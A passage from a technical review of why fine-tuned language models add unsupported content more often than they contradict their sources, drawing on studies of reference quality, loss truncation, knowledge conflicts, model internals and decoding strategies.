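For GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia, the excess is 19 points, with an uncertainty of about 9 points either way given the sample sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The kind of hallucination also differed. People usually combined something from the source with something of their own, but 66.0% of GPT-2's replies were entirely hallucinated, more than three times the rate in the references.

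Dziri and colleagues conclude that hallucination is easier to learn than faithfulness. They suggest several reasons for the excess, including exposure bias (models train on human text but generate by continuing their own), the sensitivity of log loss to noisy references, how the model picks words, and patterns learned in pretraining. They did not test these separately.

But the excess may not be typical of fine-tuned models. In the later audit, human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of T5's replies, compared with 71.4% of its references. Rashkin and colleagues used an NLI classifier instead of human raters. It judged only 23% of the Wizard of Wikipedia training replies to be supported by their evidence, compared with about 34% of replies from fine-tuned GPT-2 and 45% from fine-tuned T5. By that measure, both models were more faithful than the human replies they were trained on. The classifier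 may too readily count replies as supported when they reuse the source's wording, which the models did more than people. Still, one human study is too little evidence to conclude that fine-tuned models generally amplify the hallucinations in their training data.

On OpenDialKG, GPT-2 also seems to have added less unsupported content than its references did. When it always picked the most probable next word, 17.7% of its replies had only an extrinsic error, 2.0% had only an intrinsic one and 1.7% had both. Of the references, 54.8% contained unsupported entities. The two measures differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

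### Asking the model for its faithful style

Comparing rates cannot show whether a model learned a particular error from its references. A better test is to change what the model can learn from them. The mildest change is to keep every reference but label its style.

Rashkin and colleagues used control tokens, which are special markers at the start of the input. For each training reply, the tokens recorded whether it used the first person, how many of its words appeared in the evidence (high, medium or low), and whether an NLI classifier labeled it as entailed by the evidence. They trained the model on all the replies with these tokens. When generating, they always gave it the tokens for no first person, high overlap and entailed.

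The training objective was still log loss. If c denotes the labels, the best model now matches p_ref(y | x, c) instead of p_ref(y | x), so it learns a separate distribution for each style. If the model then adds less unsupported content, many of the earlier additions must have come from a learned style that it could avoid when given a different label.

The share of T5's replies that the classifier judged entailed rose from about 45% to 89%. The human ratings are better evidence, because the labels came from the same classifier. On a five-point scale, faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 and objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66.

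The human audit by Dziri and colleagues was less favourable to CTRL. On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL hallucinated in 36.0% of its replies, against 81.2% for plain GPT-2. But another 42.0% of its replies were "uncooperative", meaning faithful to the source but unsuited to the conversation. Many of these copied large parts of the evidence. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, someone says they have no sense of balance and find even a bicycle hard to ride, and the model with control tokens responds with a fact about the use of unicycles in activities like mountain biking. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the reference replies.

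On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, CTRL hallucinated about as often as the references did. This may be partly because the sources in these datasets are much longer, averaging 215 and 300 words, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia.

Neither study measured contradictions separately. Rashkin and colleagues combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into one non-entailed class because they only needed to know whether a reply was supported. One of their examples suggests that the control tokens may be less effective against contradictions. In it, a user asks whether George Foreman invented the George Foreman grill, which, according to the evidence, Michael Boehm created. GPT-2 wrongly answered yes with and without the tokens, though it also named Boehm each time.

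### Training on corrected conversations

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *FAITHDIAL* by changing the references. Crowd workers went through more than 5,000 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and rewrote the wizard's replies wherever they were unfaithful, vague or uncooperative, editing 84.7% of them. In the edited conversations, the wizard admits when its source doesn't answer a question. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the originals.

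The team then fine-tuned T5 on each version and had people rate 200 replies from each model. Hallucinations fell from 55.8% with the original dataset to 23.2% with the corrected one. This is the strongest evidence in this line of research that models learn from their references to add unsupported content, since the task stayed the same and the corrected dataset was only about a third the size of the original.

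A model that fitted the corrected references perfectly would hallucinate in about 5.6% of its replies. T5 did so about four times as often. By this rough estimate, most of its remaining hallucinations had a cause other than the references. Ji and colleagues likewise report that hallucination persists when references diverge very little from their sources.

Even when T5 was fine-tuned on the original Wizard of Wikipedia data first and the corrected conversations second, it hallucinated in 20.9% of its replies. The tendency to add unsupported content seems fairly easy to train away. The corrected conversations also helped on other datasets. On TopicalChat, T5 hallucinated in 41.0% of replies after training on the corrected conversations and in 71.4% after training on TopicalChat itself.

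However, the corrections removed personal claims as well as unsupported facts. About half of the hallucinations in the original references were personal, so much of the improvement may come from the bot no longer claiming to have a personal life. The raters did not separate personal claims from factual additions, or additions from contradictions.

In *Dial BEINFO for Faithfulness*, Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-T5 on the corrected conversations and on a second set of questions and answers. They mixed four irrelevant passages into each source and included some questions with no relevant passage, for which the correct response was to ask the user to clarify or rephrase. On a dataset not used in training, the similarity of the models' answers to the source rose by 4 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, depending on model size. Copying the source also raises this score,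 so it is weaker evidence than human ratings.

### Ignoring references that are hard to predict

Correcting references by hand takes a lot of work, so Kang and Hashimoto looked for a way to make training ignore the bad ones. They read 300 Gigaword titles and found that 35% required facts from outside the article text. The average log loss of these titles was 34.3, compared with 20.5 for titles that the text entailed. The weekday example suggests a reason for this gap, since a model can learn to expect a day but cannot predict which one.

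Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train the model normally for a while, so that its losses become informative.
2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that separates the hardest share c of the examples from the rest.
3. Continue training, but skip every example above that threshold.

The mathematical case rests on total variation distance, which measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's text from human text. Suppose a model fits 65% of the references perfectly and never writes anything like the other 35%. Its total variation distance from the references is only 0.35, but its log loss is infinite. Ordinary training therefore rules out a model that imitates only the faithful references. Kang and Hashimoto prove that after dropping a share c of the references, the log loss on the rest still limits the distance:

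TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p̂) + 2c + c²

Here p_t is the distribution of the remaining references. A low loss on the easier references therefore still guarantees that the model's text somewhat resembles human text.

They dropped 60% of the examples, far more than the 35% that needed outside facts. To generate a title, they sampled several and chose from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers then scored how much of each title's information was in the article. The new method scored 3.79, the human titles 3.63, and the ordinary model with beam search (which looks for a highly probable whole sequence) 3.51. Some of the gain may come from choosing the most probable titles rather than from the change in training.

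The T5 experiments on Wizard of Wikipedia are a cleaner test. When T5 trained on the original conversations, loss truncation reduced the rate of human-rated hallucinations from 55.8% to 42.5%. With the corrected conversations, the rate was 23.2% without truncation and 24.2% with it. The explanation predicts this, because the corrected data had few bad references left to drop.

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tracked BART and PEGASUS through fine-tuning and found a similar pattern for individual words. In one XSum reference summary about a suspect package at a political party's offices, BART soon gave a high probability to "package", which was in the article. It learned "Party", which the article did not support, later and with less confidence. As training on XSum continued, BART's summaries shared more words with the references, but an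 automatic checker found more factual errors in them. When Goyal and colleagues skipped high-loss words late in training, factuality improved substantially.

The kind of addition may explain why this seems to conflict with the view that hallucination is easier to learn than faithfulness. A remark such as "I love green" is easy to predict because it suits many conversations, but the name of a party or a day of the week is not. Loss truncation should work better on specific details like these.

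Loss truncation, which drops high-loss examples during training, fails when bad references are not harder to predict than good ones. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found this problem on several datasets. It used the loss on names and other entities rather than on the whole text, which reduced hallucinated entities by 22% on one text-simplification dataset and 7.2% on another. Filtering the training data with similar signals reduced hallucination on CNN/Daily Mail by up to 26.8%.

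### An experiment that counted the errors separately

Dušek and colleagues measured additions and contradictions separately while changing the training data. They trained models from scratch, instead of using pretrained ones, to turn a restaurant record with details such as name, price range and area into a sentence. An automatic script compared each human-written sentence with its record, and they corrected the record wherever the two disagreed. They also made versions of the training data that corrected only the facts people had added or only those people had left out.

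The table shows results for the simplest version of the TGen model on corrected test data, as percentages of the facts in the records. A wrong value is a contradiction because the record gives a different one.

| Training data | Added | Wrong value | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34% | 0.15% | 9.81% |
| Only additions corrected | 0.02% | 0.02% | 11.58% |
| Only omissions corrected | 0.43% | 0.26% | 2.84% |
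| Fully corrected | 0.17% | 0.25% | 1.31% |

The main error in this experiment was omission, and correcting the training data removed most of the omissions. This supports the general idea that models learn habits from their references, including habits other than adding content. Correcting only the additions nearly eliminated added facts, as the explanation predicts, but it also nearly eliminated wrong values. Full correction halved the additions and left wrong values slightly more common than before. Because these rates are so low, a few errors can change these results, so the experiment is only weak evidence that additions and contradictions respond differently.

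A second model, SC-LSTM, made many more errors of both kinds. It added facts at a rate of 7.73% and gave wrong values at a rate of 9.52%, so contradictions were slightly more common than additions. Fully correcting the data changed these rates only to 7.89% and 8.44%, so the errors came mostly from the model rather than the data.

The form of the source probably matters. The records have only eight possible attributes, and many of the original test records fill in all eight. When a record is full, a false statement about any of those attributes contradicts it.

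### Newer fine-tuning methods

Training with log loss gives a model only examples to imitate, while preference training also gives it examples to avoid. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another. The preferred response was a correct summary, and the rejected one was the same summary with errors inserted.

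The benefit was largest for small models. For the smallest version of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, an overall faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.73 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.77 with preference training. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 0.95 to 0.96 with either method. A large current model may therefore have much less to gain from better references than GPT-2 or T5 did.

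Lakara and colleagues also varied the errors inserted into the rejected summaries. When the only errors were false names and other entities, the smallest model scored 0.71, slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a little unsupported information raised the score to 0.77, but adding a lot left it at 0.71. Examples of additions seem to help if they are subtle. But the score covers all errors together, so it is unclear whether the model made fewer additions, fewer contradictions or both.

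### Learning facts the model did not know

If a reference contains a fact that is neither in the source nor in the model's memory, training rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for. Several researchers have suggested that this teaches models to make things up.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman et al. (2024) tested the idea on factual questions without a source document. They asked PaLM 2 each question many times, using ten different prompts, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

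The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If training stopped when performance on held-out questions was best, they did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. If training continued until the model had learned everything, accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula describes the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, the model should answer about 40.6% of test questions correctly after learning only the known half, and about 36.4% after learning both halves.

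As in the XSum results, the model learned unpredictable content late in training, and its errors increased as it did. Stopping training earlier or removing that content should therefore reduce errors in both cases. But a wrong answer given without a source document is neither an addition nor a contradiction in the sense used here, so these results support the mechanism but do not explain why additions are more common than contradictions.

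Later work suggests that models learn particular facts and phrases as well as a general tendency to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), expert evaluators examined 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fine-tuned models and traced 87% of them to the fine-tuning data, often to an example on a related subject. When a model is writing from a source document, a phrase carried over this way would usually be an unsupported addition. It would contradict the source only if the source gave a different answer on the same point.

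## Why does a model that partly ignores its source add to it and seldom contradict it?

Phrases that a model carries over from fine-tuning usually add to the source rather than contradict it, and the same is probably true of anything else it writes from memory. This suggests an explanation for the imbalance that doesn't depend on what the references contain. A model that follows its source loosely fills in with plausible text on the topic, and most such text is about things the source never mentions.

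### Falling back on memory

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text without any source, and that ability remains after fine-tuning. If the source x has little influence at some step, the probability of the next word, p(y_t | x, y_<t), will be close to p(y_t | y_<t), which depends only on the words already written. Those words are enough to keep the output fluent and on topic.

Maynez and colleagues blamed intrinsic errors on weak understanding of the document. They suggested that extrinsic errors occur when the decoder (the part that writes the output) gets too little information from the document, so it behaves like an open-ended language model and brings in outside material. They did not test this directly.

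van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed that a model defaults to words that were frequent in training when it is uncertain how to continue. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next-word probabilities:

H = −Σ p(y | x, y_<t) log p(y | x, y_<t)

Entropy is low when a model gives one word most of the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many words. On 500 XSum summaries with human labels, BART's entropy averaged 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported span and 2.39 at supported words. For a Transformer without pretraining, the averages were 4.20 and 3.69. But journalists wrote these summaries, so entropy was higher where a person had added something. That would happen anyway if the added details were hard to predict from the article, and it doesn't show what the models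 would have written there.

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, tested more directly whether a model needs its source. For each word, or piece of a word, in BART's XSum summaries, they compared the fine-tuned model's prediction when given the article with two predictions made without it, one by the same model and one by the original pretrained model. Both closely matched the prediction made with the article in 17.6% of cases, and neither did in 69.6%, where the article was therefore necessary.

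About half of the 17.6% were function words such as "of" and "the", but some were names. After "Sadiq", for example, the model could produce "Khan" without seeing the article. In a few cases, the model had memorized different continuations in pretraining and fine-tuning. In one CNN/Daily Mail example, the article was about Kylie Jenner, and the summary began "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". Without the article, the pretrained model gave a probability of 99% to "Jenner", and the fine-tuned model gave 99% to the first part of "Minogue".

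BART could clearly supply some names with high confidence from memory alone. But these percentages are not error rates, because the article may well support a word that the model could have guessed. A matching guess also doesn't prove that the full model didn't use the article.

### Why text from memory is mostly neutral

The passage on New York's boroughs gives their number and names, describes each as a county and dates their merger to 1898. A model writing about New York from memory might mention the population, the subway, the museums or the weather. None of that can contradict the passage. The model can contradict it only by getting one of the few points it covers wrong.

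A toy model makes the argument easier to examine. Its numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose that a language model writes many separate details about a topic:

- The source fixes a share s of these details, meaning that it gives a value for each of them.
- When the source fixes a detail, the model uses the source's value with probability c and otherwise takes a value from memory.
- A value from memory differs from the source's value with probability q.

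Any detail that the source does not fix is an unsupported addition, so the rates are:

additions = 1 − s

contradictions = s(1 − c)q

| s | c | q | Additions | Contradictions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.024 | 17 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 to 4 |

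In the top row, additions outnumber contradictions by 17 to 1, even though the model's memory disagrees with the source four times out of five. The bottom row has the same c and q, but the source covers nearly everything the model writes, and contradictions outnumber additions. The two are equally common when s = 1/(1 + (1 − c)q), which is about 0.96 for these values of c and q. HALoGEN, a later benchmark, found a reversal in newer models.

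Careless reading alone does not produce a large imbalance. If s stays at 0.60 and the model uses the source's value only half the time, the ratio of additions to contradictions falls to 1.7 to 1. If it never uses the source's value, contradictions outnumber additions, at 0.48 against 0.40. The explanation therefore also requires a separate assumption, that the model strays from the points the source covers. This seems likely for a model that makes little use of its source.

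Additions do not depend on c. A model that reproduces the source's details more accurately will contradict it less, but it will add just as much unless it also keeps to what the source covers. Whether it does depends partly on the habits it learned from its references.

The value of q also matters. Most sources in these datasets are accurate, and pretrained models have learned many common facts, so a model that ignores the source may still agree with it. This makes contradictions rarer even when the model makes no more use of the source.

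Real data fit the general pattern. Restaurant records specify most of the attributes a sentence about a restaurant can mention, and in the experiments by Dušek and colleagues, SC-LSTM gave wrong values slightly more often than it added facts. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, counted the characters in each type of labelled error in part of RAGTruth. Baseless information took up about 12 times as much text as conflicts in answers to questions, and about twice as much in news summaries. Nobody measured s in either case, but one possible reason for the difference is that a summary has to stay with the events in the article, while an answer can include anything relevant to the question.

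The toy model leaves out several things:

- It has no misreading. A model that attaches an event to the wrong person can contradict its source using nothing but the source's own words, so the formula probably gives too few contradictions.
- It treats details as independent, although one wrong detail often leads to others that fit with it.
- It assumes that the source may have gaps. If readers take the source to be complete, many false additions become contradictions.
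- It counts details, whereas benchmarks such as BEGIN label whole sentences, and one label can hide another.

### How closely the models followed their sources

One piece of evidence on c comes from a side experiment in the original BEGIN paper, *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (2021). Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues needed bad replies to train an automatic checker, so they altered the source text, had their fine-tuned GPT-2 reply to the altered version, and paired the reply with the original text.

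GPT-2's replies changed when the researchers replaced names or verbs in the source, or swapped a sentence's subject and object. After they edited one sentence to say the Chihuahua was named after "the state of Maine in Rochester", GPT-2 replied that Chihuahuas are very friendly and that Maine's mayor loves them. When they negated a sentence or replaced an adjective with its opposite, the replies did not reflect the change, so they had to create contradictions by editing human replies. They concluded that such systems ground their replies in the document only "to a fairly limited extent".

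The paper describes this test as an initial experiment and gives no figures for it, but the Chihuahua reply suggests how a model with limited grounding behaves. GPT-2 used the new name, Maine, in a plausible statement that the evidence did not support. A model like this will mostly add unsupported content. It will also contradict its source whenever the source contains an unexpected "not", but encyclopedia sentences seldom do.

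The toy model gives a rough idea of how well this fits the BEGIN counts. If we count each reply that made specific claims as one detail, s is 0.47. If q is 0.8, GPT-2 and T5 must have used the evidence's value about 98% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a model that overlooks negation. If q is 0.2, the figure drops to about 91%. So either the models' memories usually agreed with the evidence, or the benchmark missed some contradictions, as we would expect from its labelling order, or both.

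### Copying removes additions more easily than misreadings

PtGen, which can copy words from the article, had the lowest rate of extrinsic errors in the XSum study (63.3% of summaries) and the highest rate of intrinsic ones (19.9%). Maynez and colleagues interpreted this as a trade-off in which the mechanism copies well but cannot make the inferences needed to correctly combine what it copies.

The XSum figures only weakly support that. BertS2S, which has no such mechanism, had an extrinsic rate of 64.1%, less than a point higher than PtGen's, and the four systems did not differ significantly in intrinsic errors. The CNN/Daily Mail results are more convincing. PtGen copied much more there and added almost no outside material, but it still misreported some of the content.

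A model that can only copy from a passage keeps outside material out of its answers, but it can still copy the wrong thing. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained a version of RoBERTa to answer questions by selecting a span of the passage. They then replaced the answer in each passage with another name, date or number. The model almost never gave the old answer. But on questions it had answered correctly before the change, it gave neither the old answer nor the new one at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 such responses, 65% were unrelated spans from the passage.

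### Memory and copying inside the model

Studies of model internals have tried to observe the two influences separately. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, examined Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth. A Transformer passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from other tokens, including those in the source. Feed-forward layers then add further information, which earlier research links to knowledge stored during training. The team devised a score for each:

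- The external context score takes the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most, averages their final vectors and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the vector for the current output token. A high score means that the output resembles the material the head attended to.
- The parametric knowledge score converts the vector into word probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward layer and measures the difference. A high score means that the layer changed the prediction a lot.

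In hallucinated responses, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores than in truthful ones, and the later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores. We would expect this pattern if the model was using its source less and its memory more.

Both scores are imperfect measures, however. An added detail resembles the source less than a supported one does, so a low context score may partly duplicate the label. A feed-forward layer can also change a prediction for reasons unrelated to a remembered fact.

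Sun and colleagues therefore also ran two interventions. In one, they substituted random noise for the attention scores of 32 heads that tend to copy. In the other, they multiplied the contribution of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the model's predictions of truthful responses much more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. These results support the idea that the selected heads and layers matter for faithful writing, but they do not show whether disturbing them leads to additions or contradictions. The labels in the main analysis also combined the two.

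The study also suggests that a model can hallucinate without ignoring its source. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that Llama-2's attention was on the relevant part of the source in 77.5% of the cases where it hallucinated. The model seems to have lost the information afterwards. This figure probably applies more to contradictions than to additions, since a pure addition may have no relevant passage to attend to.

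Yamada and Arase did separate the error types. They trained a small model to match each word of a response to words in the source, and treated a weak match as a sign of hallucination. The method caught 76% of evident baseless information and 83% of the subtle kind, but only 16% of evident conflicts and 18% of subtle ones. According to them, a conflict needs closely related text in the source, so the wrong word still matches well. One response said a professional association had "urged" certain laws, when in the source it opposed them. The method correctly matched the two verbs and accepted the error because the match was so strong.

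The base-rate argument implies this difference, because contradictions occur where the source has a corresponding detail and additions occur where it does not. The difference may be exaggerated, because good and bad words were hard to tell apart before training and the training data probably contained far more unsupported text than contradictions.

Attention patterns have not yet provided a similar separation. *The Map of Misbelief* tested whether low attention to the input can reveal errors. When Qwen-2.5-7B was given passages that contradicted themselves, a measure using attention to the input scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, which checks whether repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.47. The model apparently tended to repeat the same ungrounded answer, so consistency did not indicate support. But attention to the preceding word alone scored 0.71,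 so attention to the input added little. The paper's "intrinsic" category also combines contradictions with invented answers to questions that the passage leaves open.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that a single adjustment can shift small models between memory and copying. They wrote pairs of contexts containing the same false answer. One context stated it as the answer to the question, for example by placing Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. The other mentioned the Americas in an unrelated sentence about seeds. They averaged the model's internal vectors over each kind of context and took the difference:

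v = μ_irrelevant − μ_relevant

Adding a multiple of v at one layer made the model rely more on its memory, and subtracting it made the model copy more from the context. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer when the context stated a false one. After the team added 30 times v, it gave the true answer 66% of the time. Pushing a model towards copying required subtracting only 3 times v and worked at more positions in the input, while pushing it towards memory often made its output less fluent.

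Without any adjustment, these models copied an answer that the context stated and answered from memory when the context only mentioned a name in passing. In grounded generation, this behaviour adds unsupported content but does not contradict the source. The team prompted the models to behave this way and kept only questions that the models could answer both from memory and by copying, so the results do not show how often models do this naturally.

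### When memory and source disagree

The base-rate argument does not apply when a question is about a detail that the source specifies and the model learned a different answer in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. In the toy model, s and q are then both 1, so additions are impossible and contradictions occur at a rate of 1 − c.

Longpre and colleagues created such conflicts for T5, which writes its answers freely. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. In one passage, they changed the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 from Germany to Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". T5 gave the old answer up to 20% of the time when fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and up to 75% of the time when fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions on news articles.

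They also calculated a memorization ratio, where p_o is the share of old answers and p_s the share of new answers taken from the passage:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

For the Natural Questions model, the ratio was 29.5% on training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The memory that competed with the passage therefore seems to have come mostly from fine-tuning, not pretraining. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio also rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

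Training on poorly matched passages also raised the ratio. If the passage often lacks the answer, training does less to make the model rely on it, much as XSum references teach a summarizer to go beyond the article. Training on passages that always contained the answer nearly eliminated the problem. So did mixing in passages with substituted answers, which cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

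Some of the errors may come from the altered passages. Human readers found the expected answer in 82% of them, compared with 91% of the originals. A high rate of contradiction in this test also does not necessarily mean a high rate in ordinary writing. If a model used its memory 20% of the time, with s at 0.60 and q at 0.8, it would make about four additions for every contradiction. If it used its memory 75% of the time, the two would be almost equally common.

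*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes the literature as inconsistent, with models sometimes favouring memory and sometimes a coherent context. A model can also copy a name while missing what the passage asserts about it. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes experiments in which Chen and colleagues changed passages so they no longer supported an answer. The models largely ignored the change and still gave the name that looked like the answer, which resembles GPT-2's response to altered evidence in BEGIN.

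Instructions can almost completely stop a model from answering from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages. When the model was given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. It therefore added nothing, but it also left unanswered many questions it could have answered correctly from memory. The task called for short answers and allowed the model to reply that it had too little information, an option that a model writing a summary or a conversational reply doesn't usually have.

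## How does the choice of words during generation affect the two errors?

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a separate procedure called decoding uses them to choose one. If the model usually gives its highest probability to a word the source supports, choosing at random would produce errors that a stricter procedure would avoid. In experiments, random choice increases both additions and contradictions, but additions are more common even without it.

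### Four ways to choose a word

- Greedy search always takes the most probable next word.
- Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest total probability. With only one partial text, it is the same as greedy search.
- Top-k sampling chooses at random among the k most probable words, favouring the more probable ones.
- Nucleus sampling chooses at random from the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. When p is low, often only one word qualifies, so the result is close to greedy search.

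### One model, five settings

For *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, where the source is a set of facts from a knowledge graph, such as "*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl". They generated 300 replies with each of five decoding settings, and three annotators judged every reply. An extrinsic error here is a claim that matches no fact in the relevant part of the graph, such as that Jay Roach directed *Titanic*. An intrinsic error wrongly connects two names that are both in the graph.

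| Decoding | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 18.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 25.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 23.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 28.3% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

Extrinsic errors outnumber intrinsic ones under every setting, by about 9 to 1 with greedy search and 4 to 1 with top-k sampling. Greedy search involves no randomness, yet it produced more than 60% as many extrinsic-only replies as top-k sampling, so sampling cannot be the main cause of the additions. The unsupported entities in the OpenDialKG references are a more likely cause.

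Sampling seems to increase intrinsic errors more than extrinsic ones. Switching from greedy search to top-k sampling raised the extrinsic-only rate by a factor of 1.6 and the intrinsic-only rate by a factor of 3.5. This may be because, when the source contains the right name, the model usually ranks it first but gives some probability to other names in the source. Greedy search never picks those other names, but sampling sometimes does. An addition may be the model's first choice, in which case greedy search produces it too.

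However, the greedy rate for intrinsic errors represents only six replies. The study's 90% intervals for these errors, 2.00 ± 3.5 for greedy search and 7.00 ± 2.6 for top-k sampling, overlap, while those for extrinsic errors do not. Nucleus sampling also did slightly worse overall with p = 0.5 than with p = 0.9, so more randomness did not always mean more errors.

In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) repeated the test with the same kind of model and dataset. They collected 200 replies for each of four settings and divided the errors into eight types.

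| Decoding | All extrinsic | All intrinsic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 18.78% | 2.30% | 8 to 1 |
| Beam search | 17.12% | 3.48% | 5 to 1 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 26.57% | 5.03% | 5 to 1 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 27.27% | 9.60% | 3 to 1 |

The pattern is the same, which makes the steeper rise in intrinsic errors more believable. Under every setting, the most common error was an outside name similar to the expected one, which appeared in 9% to 16% of replies. Most of the extra intrinsic errors under nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 either reused a name from earlier in the conversation or followed from an earlier hallucinated name. Together, these two types rose from 0.9% to 7.3%.

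The rates for the finer categories are less reliable than the totals. Some are below one reply in 200, so the rates are presumably averages over annotators. The team also rejected 21% of the crowd workers' submissions for poor quality.

### Decoding matters less where references add more

Summarization gives a useful comparison because additions are the main error on XSum but rare on CNN/Daily Mail. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, generated summaries with BART on both datasets. The table gives error scores from Goyal and Durrett's automatic checker, where lower is better.

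| Decoding | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.30 | 63.49 |
| Greedy | 8.15 | 65.35 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 21.61 | 76.20 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, nucleus sampling's score was more than six times beam search's (higher is worse). On XSum, it was only 1.2 times as high, and even the best setting left a very high score. This fits the idea that BART learned from its XSum references to add unsupported content. If most references for a certain kind of article contain an addition, adding something is the most probable continuation, so a method that searches for probable text, such as beam search, will keep the addition.

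The checker does not distinguish between the two errors, and the scores on XSum have less room to improve. Still, like the OpenDialKG results, the comparison suggests that careful decoding removes occasional errors more easily than errors the model has learned to make.

A model that is confidently wrong can also repeat its error when it samples another answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident hallucinations in Mistral and Qwen models by generating each answer ten times. At moderate randomness, 68% to 72% of the new answers repeated the wrong name, and fewer than 7.1% gave the right one.

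### One invented detail can lead to another

Decoding also affects later words, because each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Fine-tuning does not prepare a model well for this:

1. In training, the model predicts each word of a reference from the source and the preceding words that a person wrote.
2. In generation, it predicts each word from the source and the preceding words that it generated itself.
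3. If those words include an invented detail, the model is continuing a kind of text that it may not have seen in training. The most probable continuation may then be one that fits the invention.

During training, a language model predicts each word from human-written text, but during generation it predicts from words it has already produced. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In one conversation from the *Neural Path Hunter* study, GPT-2 was given facts about Roald Dahl and replied that he "also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man". Both books are by H. G. Wells. The first title would have made the second more likely, although one example cannot show that this is why GPT-2 added it.

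The main experimental evidence comes from translation. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German-to-English model on medical text and tested it on four other kinds of text, including film subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, the model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", a warning that would suit a medicine leaflet.

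They then trained the model further with a method called minimum risk training. The model generates several translations, and training raises the probability of those that score better against the reference. Because the model now learns from its own output, the mismatch largely disappears. Hallucinations on the unfamiliar kinds of text fell from 33% to 26%.

They also compared the probabilities that the original model gave to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the later predictions did not strongly penalize a translation that had started badly.

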